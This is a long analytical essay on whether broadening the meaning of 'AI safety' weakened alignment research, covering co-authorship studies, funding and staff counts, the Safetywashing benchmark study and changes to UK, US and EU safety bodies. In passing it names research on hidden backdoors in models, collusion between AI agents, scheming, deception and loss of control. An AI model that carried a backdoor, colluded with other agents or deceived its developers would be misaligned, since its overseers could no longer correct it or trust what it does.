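Problems with a shared cause may also need different remedies. A developer can remove both hateful text and weapons recipes from the training data, but it needs chemists to recognise a dangerous recipe. It needs people who understand the context to recognise hateful text, since a history lesson and a threat may contain the same words. This supports Yudkowsky's view that the problems need separate thought, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini's view that the people working on them should know about each other's work. Researchers have tried to measure whether they do.

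### How separate are the researchers?

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who writes papers with whom in AI safety and AI ethics. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, published between 2020 and 2025, and kept the 6,442 that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model then judged relevant. They counted a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if it matched only one list, and as mixed if it matched both, which 9.5% did. They scored each author in the same way, based on that author's papers.

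They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and linked those who had written a paper together. They reported that 83.1% of the links joined people in the same field, and called the divide a "schism".

That figure probably exaggerates the divide. Roytburg and Miller described these links as joining people who worked exclusively in one field, but 51% of authors in the network were mixed. By their definitions, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author could never share a paper, because it would have to be both pure safety and pure ethics. So the links that cross the divide must involve mixed authors whom the calculation counted on one side or the other.

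Roytburg and Miller's result is also partly circular, because a joint paper both links its authors and counts toward each author's score. If two people have two papers each, including one they wrote together about deceptive models, that paper supplies half of each person's score and makes them look alike. They checked their result by shuffling the labels at random, but this doesn't remove the effect, because shuffling cuts the connection between authors' labels and their papers.

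Their other results are less dramatic:

| Measure | Actual network | Same network with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths between the fields that run through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Safety–ethics pairs of authors connected within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

The small group of authors who connect the two fields would thus be almost as important if the safety and ethics labels were assigned at random, because a few very well-connected people hold most research networks together. The second row is better evidence of a gap. But only 15.0% of pairs within ethics were connected in five steps, so a typical ethics researcher was slightly closer to safety researchers than to others in ethics.

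Roytburg and Miller concluded that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. But they used keywords to sort people by topic, so their method shows only that people who write about a topic tend to write with others who do. Specialists in other fields presumably do the same, and this pattern can't establish that the barriers are mainly social and institutional.

### What the two fields study

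Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, looked at research topics instead of researchers. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research, followed references from eleven influential papers, and sorted the resulting 383 papers on AI safety into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled data or corrupted images. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour and included the few papers that directly discussed existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argued that AI safety is a continuation of ordinary technological safety, and that the field should welcome people who don't share the worry about extinction.

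The review is good evidence that the Catastrophic Conception does not describe everything researchers publish as safety. It can't show what share of the field is about catastrophe, because the search ended in November 2023 and left out most preprints and all internet forums, where Soares, Christiano and Critch published the arguments that many alignment researchers care about most. The search also used "robust" as one of its three main safety terms, which brings in papers on noisy data. None of the three was "fair" or "bias", so the review provides little evidence on whether ethics belongs inside safety.

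A year later, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the two fields directly in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They took 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers from their earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They sorted papers into the two fields mainly by source, so the differences they found in topic were not assumed from the start.

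| Mostly in AI ethics | In both | Mostly in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Racial injustice | Explaining what models do | Hidden backdoors in models |
| Ways to challenge an automated decision | Misleading benchmarks | AI that improves itself |
| Management of workers by algorithm | Weak governance | Collusion between AI agents |
| Data collection without consent | Learning what people value | Dangerous exploration by systems in training |

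This is the best evidence that the two fields differ partly in subject. Even in the middle column, their aims often differ. Ethics researchers mostly study governance to establish who is liable and accountable, while safety researchers are more concerned with keeping systems reliable.

The study also found that about 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' concerns, and they classed 95.4% of the papers as "disengaged". That label is too strong, because they defined disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields. Most papers in any science would score low on such a test, and a paper on corrupted images does so just because the subject never comes up.

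The texts of AI safety and AI ethics papers have grown more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers have moved towards ethics. This is consistent with a broadening of safety research, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more uniform.

The two fields are divided partly over method. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers from both fields and interviewed 17. Participants agreed that studies of real people produce valuable evidence, but those with a technical background tended to value such studies less and to work with other disciplines less often. The gap may be wider than the study found, because Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring the fields together.

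They gave an example of the harm it can do. Computer scientists built tools to explain AI systems' decisions, assuming that explanations help people use AI well. Experiments later showed that explanations can make people trust a system too much and make worse decisions than before.

The distance between the two fields also matters when a safeguard from one interferes with a safeguard from the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite earlier findings that methods for making language models less toxic have biased them against marginalised groups. A team that tested only for toxicity would have missed this bias. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also cite a proof that achieving both robustness and privacy in learning is harder than achieving either alone.

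Harding and Kirk-Giannini want AI companies to merge their "ethics" and "safety" teams. Joint testing would probably catch conflicts like these without a merger. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found 59 papers that really bridge the two fields, and none dealt with robustness against attackers, a topic that about a fifth of the disengaged papers covered. A mathematician who proves limits on such attacks would probably gain little from sharing a manager with someone who interviews content moderators.

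## How the textbook was taken up, and whether alignment research lost ground

Hendrycks wrote his textbook for readers of any background, but most published writing about it comes from him, his colleagues or his publisher. The printed edition opens with three endorsements. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the University of Montreal, praised its introduction to the technical problems and its "clear-eyed account of the coordination problems". Krueger, who had made similar arguments about competition, called it a must-read. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, considered it the most comprehensive case that AI raises catastrophic risks, and worth reading "even if you disagree with some of Hendrycks' arguments".

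Publishers print endorsements to sell books, so these are weak evidence of the textbook's quality, but they suggest that some well-known technical researchers welcomed its broad scope.

Critical reviews of the book are very scarce. This doesn't mean that critics were persuaded, since introductory textbooks often get little attention from reviewers.

The online course is better evidence of the book's reach. The Center for AI Safety designed it for people without technical training, with nine weeks of small-group discussions followed by a four-week project. Smith, a programme manager at the Center, told an online discussion group that the course had taught more than 500 students (*AI Safety & Society Textbook*, 2025). Smith also offered lecture slides to other teachers but did not say how many universities had adopted the book. The only reply recommended a different free textbook.

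### Did technical work shrink?

If the dilution charge is right about effort, technical work should shrink, or at least grow more slowly than it would have done otherwise.

Alignment research did not shrink. By one estimate, the number of people working full-time on technical AI safety grew from about 300 in 2022 to about 600 in 2025. The number in non-technical work, such as policy research and advocacy, rose from about 100 to about 500.

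These figures are rough. They cover organisations that specialise in AI safety, so they miss many university researchers, and they rely on guesses about how many people at each organisation do relevant work. Staff at two of the listed research centres suggested corrections. One thought their centre had about 18 technical people, not the estimated 10. The other thought perhaps a quarter of the 25 non-technical people listed at theirs worked on the relevant risks. Both corrections would raise the technical share.

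Published safety research grew faster. A 2026 analysis used a language model to classify 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. Safety papers rose from 1.0% of accepted papers in 2022 to 8.3% in 2026. The analysis put papers on fairness and truthfulness in separate categories, so the rise does not come from counting ethics research as safety.

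Funding also rose steeply. Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, reported in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that in 2025 it more than doubled its commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field), and that it expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, and was nearly as large as its commitments for the whole of 2024.

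| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff at AI safety organisations | 300 (2022) | 600 (2025) |
| Non-technical staff at AI safety organisations | 100 (2022) | 500 (2025) |
| Safety papers at the three conferences | 48 (2022) | 999 (2026, before NeurIPS) |
| Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million (2024) | Over $1 billion (2026, expected) |

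Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen funders. Their figures add up to about $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026, though some money is counted twice. The bulletin doesn't separate technical work from governance, and several funders support both. For example, Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wants speed limits and off-switches for AI but also safety specifications and controls built into hardware.

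Governments have paid for alignment research too. *The Alignment Project*, run by the UK AI Security Institute, offered researchers up to £1 million each. AI companies and charities also support the fund, which Manifund puts at over £27 million.

### Why growth does not settle the question

These figures show that technical work did not shrink, contrary to the first half of the prediction. The second half compares what happened with what would have happened if the field had stayed narrow, so the figures cannot refute it.

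Technical workers fell from 75% of the field's estimated workforce in 2022 to 55% in 2025. If the same 1,100 people would have worked in the field in 2025 however safety was defined, and 75% of them would have done technical work, then the broadening left the field with 225 fewer technical workers than the 825 it would otherwise have had. But the headcounts would be the same if the newcomers to policy were mostly lawyers and campaigners who would never have trained a neural network, and in that case the broadening drew almost no one away from technical work.

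A trend fitted in 2022 predicted 484 technical workers in 2025, and the later count found 620, or 28% more. The difference is only weak evidence that technical alignment did well, because the forecast came before ChatGPT made AI a subject of general interest, which probably brought people into every part of the field. The later count also used a more complete list of organisations, so part of the difference may come from better counting.

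Training programmes are more informative because they show where people want to work. Research fellowships in AI safety, most of them technical, were expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, compared with perhaps several hundred from governance fellowships. Many of the research fellowships accepted fewer than 3% of applicants. Technical safety therefore seems to have enough beginners, but it is short of experienced researchers to supervise them.

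The most harmful kind of dilution would therefore be an experienced alignment researcher moving into policy and leaving several beginners without a supervisor. The institute where Soares works closed a technical programme of about ten people in 2024 when it turned to policy. That was a loss of technical effort, but it is hard to blame on a broad definition of safety, since Soares was one of the main people arguing for a narrow focus.

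The textbook can't have started the growth in non-technical work, which sped up around 2023, a year before the book was published. It probably had little influence on most researchers writing technical papers. Of the 954 conference papers from 2026 whose full text was available, only 150 had a traceable link to a specialist safety organisation or funder. Most of the growth came from researchers outside that community, who may never have followed its arguments about definitions.

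The conference papers offer some support for Soares's complaint that easier technical problems crowd out harder ones. Of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019, 657 were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and 457 about alignment training. Only 34 were about scheming and deception, and nine about control (keeping a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned). Much research on scheming, deception and control appears outside conferences, so the true imbalance is probably smaller.

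Alignment also competes for talent with the building of more powerful AI systems, a much larger field than governance. Olson (2026), in a newspaper column titled *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed that everyone working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight, and described AI companies' spending on safety staff as negligible compared with their spending on more powerful systems. If that is even roughly right, a talented machine learning graduate who doesn't go into alignment is much more likely to be building models than writing policy papers.

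To test the charge of dilution properly, researchers could ask people who took broad or narrow courses what their plans had been before the course, then follow both groups for several years. Many courses turn away applicants, so an organiser with enough suitable ones could assign them to a broad or narrow course at random. The difference in how many became alignment researchers would directly measure dilution among students.

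### Safety tests that measure ability

The Center for AI Safety kept doing technical research after Hendrycks published the textbook. The 2025 headcount lists five technical staff and five in advocacy, but the technical figure looks low, because nine of the twelve people credited on a technical paper from July 2024 gave the Center as an affiliation, though three of the nine also belonged to universities. Hendrycks also worked on policy, including *Superintelligence Strategy* in 2025. These examples show that he did not abandon either kind of work, but not how the Center divided its effort.

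*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, July 2024) is about how technical researchers use the word "safety". It tested whether benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) presented as measures of safety actually measure something else. Hendrycks contributed the idea and was a co-author. The worry was that a company could train a larger model, see its "safety" scores rise along with its other scores, and advertise this as progress on safety.

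Their method had three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense.
2. They used a statistical technique called principal component analysis to combine these scores into one number for each model. This number accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models' scores.
3. They ranked the models by this number and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relation, and −100% means the reverse order.

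Tests of general ability correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark with a similar correlation is hard to distinguish from another ability test. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
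| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats different groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | It avoids American social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | It resists tricks that people use to get harmful answers | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

About half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general ability, including MT-Bench, which researchers often used to measure alignment. Discrim-Eval and CrowS-Pairs were among the tests largely separate from ability, and both measure bias, a central subject of AI ethics. By this standard, some research that people might accuse of diluting safety was easier to distinguish from ordinary AI development than some research called "alignment."

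The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of subject. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. One was the Brier score, and the other measured calibration error alone. A model that is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, though it makes many mistakes. A model that is always 99% confident and is right 95% of the time is overconfident. The second model still gets the better Brier score, about 0.05 against 0.24 (lower is better), because it is more accurate. Across real language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for the measure of calibration error alone.

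Using the label "safety" loosely can hide an increase in danger. As models became more capable, they scored better on ETHICS and TruthfulQA, but they also gained knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. A company that reported only those scores could say its new model was safer even though the overall risk had gone up.

Ren and colleagues thought this could happen without anyone intending to deceive. People tend to assume that work by a famous safety researcher is safety work, and scientists applying for grants have a reason to describe ordinary research as safety research. Limiting the field to machine learning, with no sociologists or lawyers, would not have prevented this confusion, because it arose within machine learning.

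Their remedy was to define "AI safety" in machine learning research as a set of clear goals that researchers can separate from general ability by measurement. Hendrycks thus supported a demanding technical definition within months of launching a very broad textbook. The definition and the textbook are compatible, since someone can study society as well as models and still insist that a test of models should measure what it is meant to measure.

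But defenders of technical alignment might object to *Safetywashing* more than to the textbook. Ren and colleagues concluded that alignment theory, which reasons back from a future catastrophe to present research problems, was "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding machine learning safety. Their results do not support a conclusion that strong. They show that popular alignment benchmarks were poor measures of any property separate from general capabilities. Soares could readily accept that, since MT-Bench could not reveal whether a model would deceive its developers once it was powerful enough to succeed.

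A high correlation also doesn't mean that a property is unimportant for safety. Better pilots crash less often, for example, and their skill is still a safety matter. Ren and colleagues were mainly concerned with where to put effort, since a problem that shrinks as models improve needs less help from safety researchers than one that persists or grows.

### Later checks on the benchmarks

The models that Ren and colleagues tested were old by the end of 2026, and later work has looked more at AI agents. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests how likely models are to do dangerous things, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 (10% on the scale above) between safety and a popular measure of general ability. This fits a pattern in the 2024 results, where scores on tests of moral knowledge correlated closely with general ability but scores on tests of behaviour did not. Ren and colleagues had warned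 against relying on that distinction without measuring each new test's correlation with ability.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. They found that the link between safety scores and general ability depended on the scoring method. R-Judge, for example, asks a model to read records of an agent's actions and decide whether they were unsafe. More knowledgeable models did much better on the benchmark's usual score, but they were hardly any better at recognising harmless records as harmless. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results.

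The benchmarks also gave conflicting results about which models were safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best score of 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. On R-Judge it recognised only 4% of harmless records as harmless, the worst result of the 18. Its good AgentHarm score may partly reflect a lack of skill, since a less capable agent tends to complete less of any task, including a harmful one.

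Wang and colleagues also show how small samples can mislead. The correlation between one R-Judge measure and AgentHarm safety was −0.64 across seven models but 0.02 across 18. *Safetywashing* covers 26 models, but many came from the same few families, so its exact percentages also deserve some caution.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 81% covered only risks that their designers already knew about, and 79% mainly reported how often a model passed or failed. Only 36 distinguished between more and less serious harms.

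Yu and colleagues suggested combining a model's failure rate with how often people make each kind of request. In one test, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of harmful requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity, so it let through more than twice as large a share of the second kind. Those requests were also nearly three times as common in a sample of real conversations, which made the estimated exposure about six times as high. Their method brings the exposure part of Hendrycks's risk equation into a technical benchmark, and it requires evidence about users as well as models.

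### The opposite worry

Bender and other critics worried that talk of human extinction distracts people from present harms, the reverse of the worry about dilution. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

Participants in one group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated AI's capabilities and how likely and serious various outcomes would be.

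The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read them also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points. Every group in the third experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

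In one contrary result, from the second experiment, the extinction headlines lowered ratings of the seriousness of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The drop was just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The third experiment, which was larger, showed no such effect, so the drop may have been due to chance.

This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction worry, in which a reader who becomes more afraid of extinction stops caring about biased software. It has little bearing on dilution, because the main test studied the public, not researchers or funders. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, and years of news coverage might have a different effect.

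*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the result as evidence about individuals and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. People can rate one danger higher without rating another lower, but a regulator with twenty inspectors that assigns five to look for signs of an AI takeover has only fifteen left to check hiring software.

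## What a broad meaning of "safety" did in politics and law

In March 2024, some people in the AI industry feared that a broad definition of safety would turn decisions about which harms to regulate into a partisan dispute. Albergotti's article for Semafor, which also included Yudkowsky's case for separate names, described a panel discussion at the committee that advises the White House on AI. One attendee worried that combining content moderation, which is inherently political, with the nonpolitical task of preventing bioweapons could lead conservatives to see all AI safety as "woke AI".

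The worry was topical because Google's Gemini had recently produced pictures of America's founding fathers as Black, and the new US AI Safety Institute had a mandate covering subjects from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. Mike Solana, a vice-president at the investment firm Founders Fund, complained that confusing these subjects helped "people obsessed with the DEI stuff" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

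Alondra Nelson thought that safety had always been a broad term and that the UK was narrowing it. She pointed to subjects on the American list such as young people's mental health, fraud against older people and the surveillance of workers, and said they all had "some bipartisan support".

If breadth makes safety partisan, we would expect politicians to attack broad institutions more than narrow ones, and opinion on the added subjects to divide by party. If Nelson was right, we would expect at least some of those subjects to appeal to both parties.

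### Two institutes lose the word "safety"

In Nelson's account, Britain's AI Safety Institute was the one with a narrow view of safety, but it was the first to drop "safety" from its name. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), said that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would study the most serious risks, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would research criminal misuse with the Home Office.

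Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its focus "from the start has been on security". If both were right, the institute had done little of the work on bias that the government was disowning.

Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. He said other parts of the technology department were dealing with bias, for instance through the Fairness Innovation Challenge. He added that future risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. Technical alignment therefore stayed within the institute's scope, and the institute went on to run the Alignment Project, which funds alignment research.

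People who study AI's social effects were less happy. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The AI Now Institute objected instead to the new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), it warned that using the most advanced models for national security could itself endanger national security, because the models are vulnerable to cyber-attack.

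The American institute had the broader mandate, and its renaming was announced in harsher language. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and would represent American interests abroad to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

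In these official texts, the word "censorship" comes closest to the fear that Semafor reported, since many American conservatives use it to describe content moderation. But Lutnick objected to regulations in the same sentence. An institute that tested only whether models could help with bioweapons could also have led to regulations, so a narrow mandate might not have satisfied him.

The American list did little for people worried about losing control of AI, though they might have expected a narrower definition to help them. The official description dropped privacy and workforce skills, but the examples of demonstrable risks did not include loss of control. The centre could still study it, because the list is not exhaustive, but a preference for demonstrable risks disfavours research on dangers that have to be studied before they happen.

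Observers disagreed about how much had changed. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (MacKenzie) presented the new centre as a continuation of the institute's core mission, with bipartisan support. *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* (Carvao, 2025) described a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competition. Both can be partly right, because the centre kept testing for weapons and cyber-attacks but also took on the job of resisting foreign regulation.

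The word "safety" did not quickly return. The House Science Committee (2026) drafted a bill in June 2026 that would establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation".

### Six risks, then five, then four

In the European Union, the argument over breadth was about legal duties. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. A model normally falls into this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Act defines systemic risk only in general terms, so the European Commission appointed independent experts to write a code of practice with the details. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must comply with the Act either way.

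The experts wrote three drafts and a final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft* lists six systemic risks from the first draft, and the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) has five.

| Version | Risks every signatory had to assess | Place of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber-attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Main list |
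| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber-attacks; the same weapons; loss of human oversight; manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination | Main list, if illegal |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber-attacks; the same weapons; loss of control; manipulation | Optional list |
| Final code, July 2025 | The same four | An example to draw on when looking for further risks |

The drop from six risks to five was mostly reorganization, because the second draft put automated AI research under loss of human oversight, but the drop from five to four was a substantive change. The third draft's optional list also included risks to privacy, the environment and democratic processes, and the risk that models would produce sexual images of children.

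The experts gave a legal reason. Under the Act, a systemic risk is one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities at least equal to those of the most advanced models. A small, old model can already discriminate between job applicants, so on a strict reading discrimination is not specific to advanced capabilities. Expert-level help with building a biological weapon fits the definition much better. The experts also thought other laws, such as those on data protection and online platforms, were better suited to the risks they had made optional.

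The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, made three main replies in CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025):

- **Reach:** the Act's definition also mentions effects on fundamental rights, and its preamble names bias and discrimination. A model that thousands of companies build on can spread an old problem much further.
- **Gaps in other laws:** many of the other duties apply to the company that builds a product on a model. If the bias comes from the model, that company may be unable to remove it by redesigning the product.
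- **New forms of bias:** in research on African American English, larger models understood the dialect better but could also be more prejudiced against its speakers.

The last reply is the most effective because it is based on a form of discrimination that grows with capability, which counts even under the strict reading. The experts had a textual basis for that reading, since the Act includes the words "specific to". But the same sentence also names fundamental rights, so it is odd to treat every risk to them as optional.

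Some of the strongest objections came from the politicians who had negotiated the Act. Meyer (2025) reported in *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* that they wrote to the Commission, calling it "dangerous, undemocratic" to make these assessments voluntary. The signatories came from the centre-right, the liberals, the centre-left and the Greens, so in the European Parliament, at least, members of opposing parties defended a broad list of risks together.

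Civil society groups also protested, warning in a joint letter published by CDT (2025) that if a company had not selected an optional risk, it could refuse to share information about that risk with the businesses using its model. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had made a different complaint about the first draft in its comments, *EU AI Act*. It reversed the dilution charge, arguing that the effort spent on some of the listed risks would leave too little for risks with better recent evidence.

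The final *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) restored part of what the third draft had removed. When signatories look for risks beyond the main four, they must draw on a long list of examples that includes discrimination, privacy, the environment, non-human welfare and concentration of power. But under the code, a risk is systemic only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities. A company can therefore consider discrimination, decide that it doesn't qualify and do nothing more about it.

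The code's rules on serious incidents are stricter in this respect. A signatory that has reason to think its model led to a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights must report this within 15 days. A company might therefore have to report serious discrimination that it was never required to test for.

Loss of control stayed on the main list, and the code identifies misalignment with human intentions or values as a possible cause. This is a considerable success for people who work on technical alignment. Companies that sign the code must look for the danger that worries Soares, even though the evidence for it is much less direct than the evidence for biased software.

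### Did breadth cause the narrowing?

Within about a year of safety acquiring a broad meaning, the British and American governments had dropped the word and the EU's experts had demoted discrimination. This sequence seems to support the fear that Semafor reported, but the first institute to change its name was Britain's, which had a narrow mandate. If a broad mandate had provoked the reaction, Britain's institute should have been the least affected of the three.

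Party politics doesn't explain the pattern well either. A centre-left government renamed the British institute, and a Republican administration renamed the American one. In Europe, independent experts shortened the list, and politicians from several parties objected.

A shift in industrial policy fits all three cases better. The British announcement had "unleash growth" in its title and came with an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to improve public services and the economy. Fortune (2025) compared Kyle's tone to recent calls to avoid being risk-averse about AI. The American centre has "innovation" in its name. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a note for members of the European Parliament, described a similar change in Brussels. The Act dated from the previous Commission, and the new one wanted to simplify rules and make Europe a leader in AI.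 Several industries were also asking for a pause in the Act.

Pressure from the United States probably added to this. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "tightening the screws" on American technology companies would be a terrible mistake. Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act, told Meyer he thought there was American pressure on the code, and that it would be naive to expect concessions to satisfy the Trump administration. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) describes a workshop on the code where a participant argued for lighter requirements so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. The European Parliament members who monitored the code also said that lobbying and geopolitics had shaped it, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*.

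Industrial policy explains why governments wanted lighter rules, but not why they dropped these particular subjects. Under the EU code, companies are still expected to run demanding tests for catastrophic risks, usually with independent evaluators, and the code still includes copyright measures that many companies disliked. A test for discrimination would have added little to companies' costs, so cost alone can't explain why the experts removed it, though their reading of the Act might.

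The British announcement is the best evidence that the broad meaning of "safety" did some harm, since it suggests that a narrow organisation can suffer from the meaning other people give to its name. The institute had always worked on security, so Kyle needed to rule out work on bias and free speech only if he expected people to associate them with the word "safety". Christiano similarly feared that, because of the word "alignment", annoyance with chatbots would spread to research that had little to do with them.

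AI companies' reactions are mixed evidence. Elon Musk's company xAI said the code had "a portion that promotes AI safety" but called other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). This suggests that a narrow safety chapter can win support that a wider set of rules would lose. But xAI's specific complaint was about copyright, which few people on either side count as safety. Meta refused to sign even after the experts had shortened the list, saying the code went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025).

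Governments that wanted faster growth would probably have loosened or renamed something no matter how people defined safety. The broad definition seems to have influenced what they gave up first, which was work on bias and, in the English-speaking countries, anything that could look like policing speech. Three cases so close together aren't enough to separate the causes confidently, particularly since the American government was trying to influence the Europeans.

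### Should the movement take on more causes?

By 2026 the argument had shifted from how to define "safety" to whether campaigners who feared extinction should join forces with people who were angry about jobs, data centres or children's chatbots.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues for a coalition with "normies", ordinary people outside the movement. It describes a protest in San Francisco in March 2026 that drew at most a couple of hundred people, most of them white men. In a 2025 poll, existential risk ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argued that Congress would legislate on AI in any case, and that the organised groups that took part would shape the result.

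McCoy blamed lost jobs, surveillance and existential risk on the same small group of investors and executives who answer to nobody. This resembles the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people lose their influence as they lose their economic importance. Other popular causes fit that argument less well. A family can object to a data centre because of their electricity bill without objecting to more powerful AI, and a cheaper source of power would satisfy them.

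The commentator Anton Leicht opposed a popular movement for AI safety. He feared that safety would become an "omnicause" and that whatever law eventually passed would leave out existential risk. He thought the movement's main assets were its experts' credibility and most people's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run campaign could destroy both.

Public campaigning carried risks for the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs. It hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to lead its public engagement, and parted with him about two weeks later, after podcast clips came to light in which he said people should respond to the AI race by going to the laboratories and burning them down. Sherman later said he regretted the remark.

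*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, an essay on an internet forum, argues for more discipline about taking up other causes. It imagines an astronomer who has found an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting the Earth. Between television appearances to warn the public, she posts about housing planning laws. Even if she is right about housing, people will start to wonder whether she believes in the asteroid.

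The essay does not ask campaigners to avoid politics, which it considers impossible for people who want governments to regulate the world's richest companies. It distinguishes between two kinds:

- **Load-bearing politics** is whatever the cause requires, such as limits on computing power, licences for AI developers and international treaties.
- **Hobby politics** is everything else, such as a campaigner's opinions on immigration, feminism or the Middle East.

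Each opinion that safety advocates voice on an unrelated cause puts off some people who might have supported safety, and their colleagues lose credibility too. The essay therefore recommends that safety organisations stay non-partisan and win advocates in both parties, and that their public figures keep their views on other causes to themselves.

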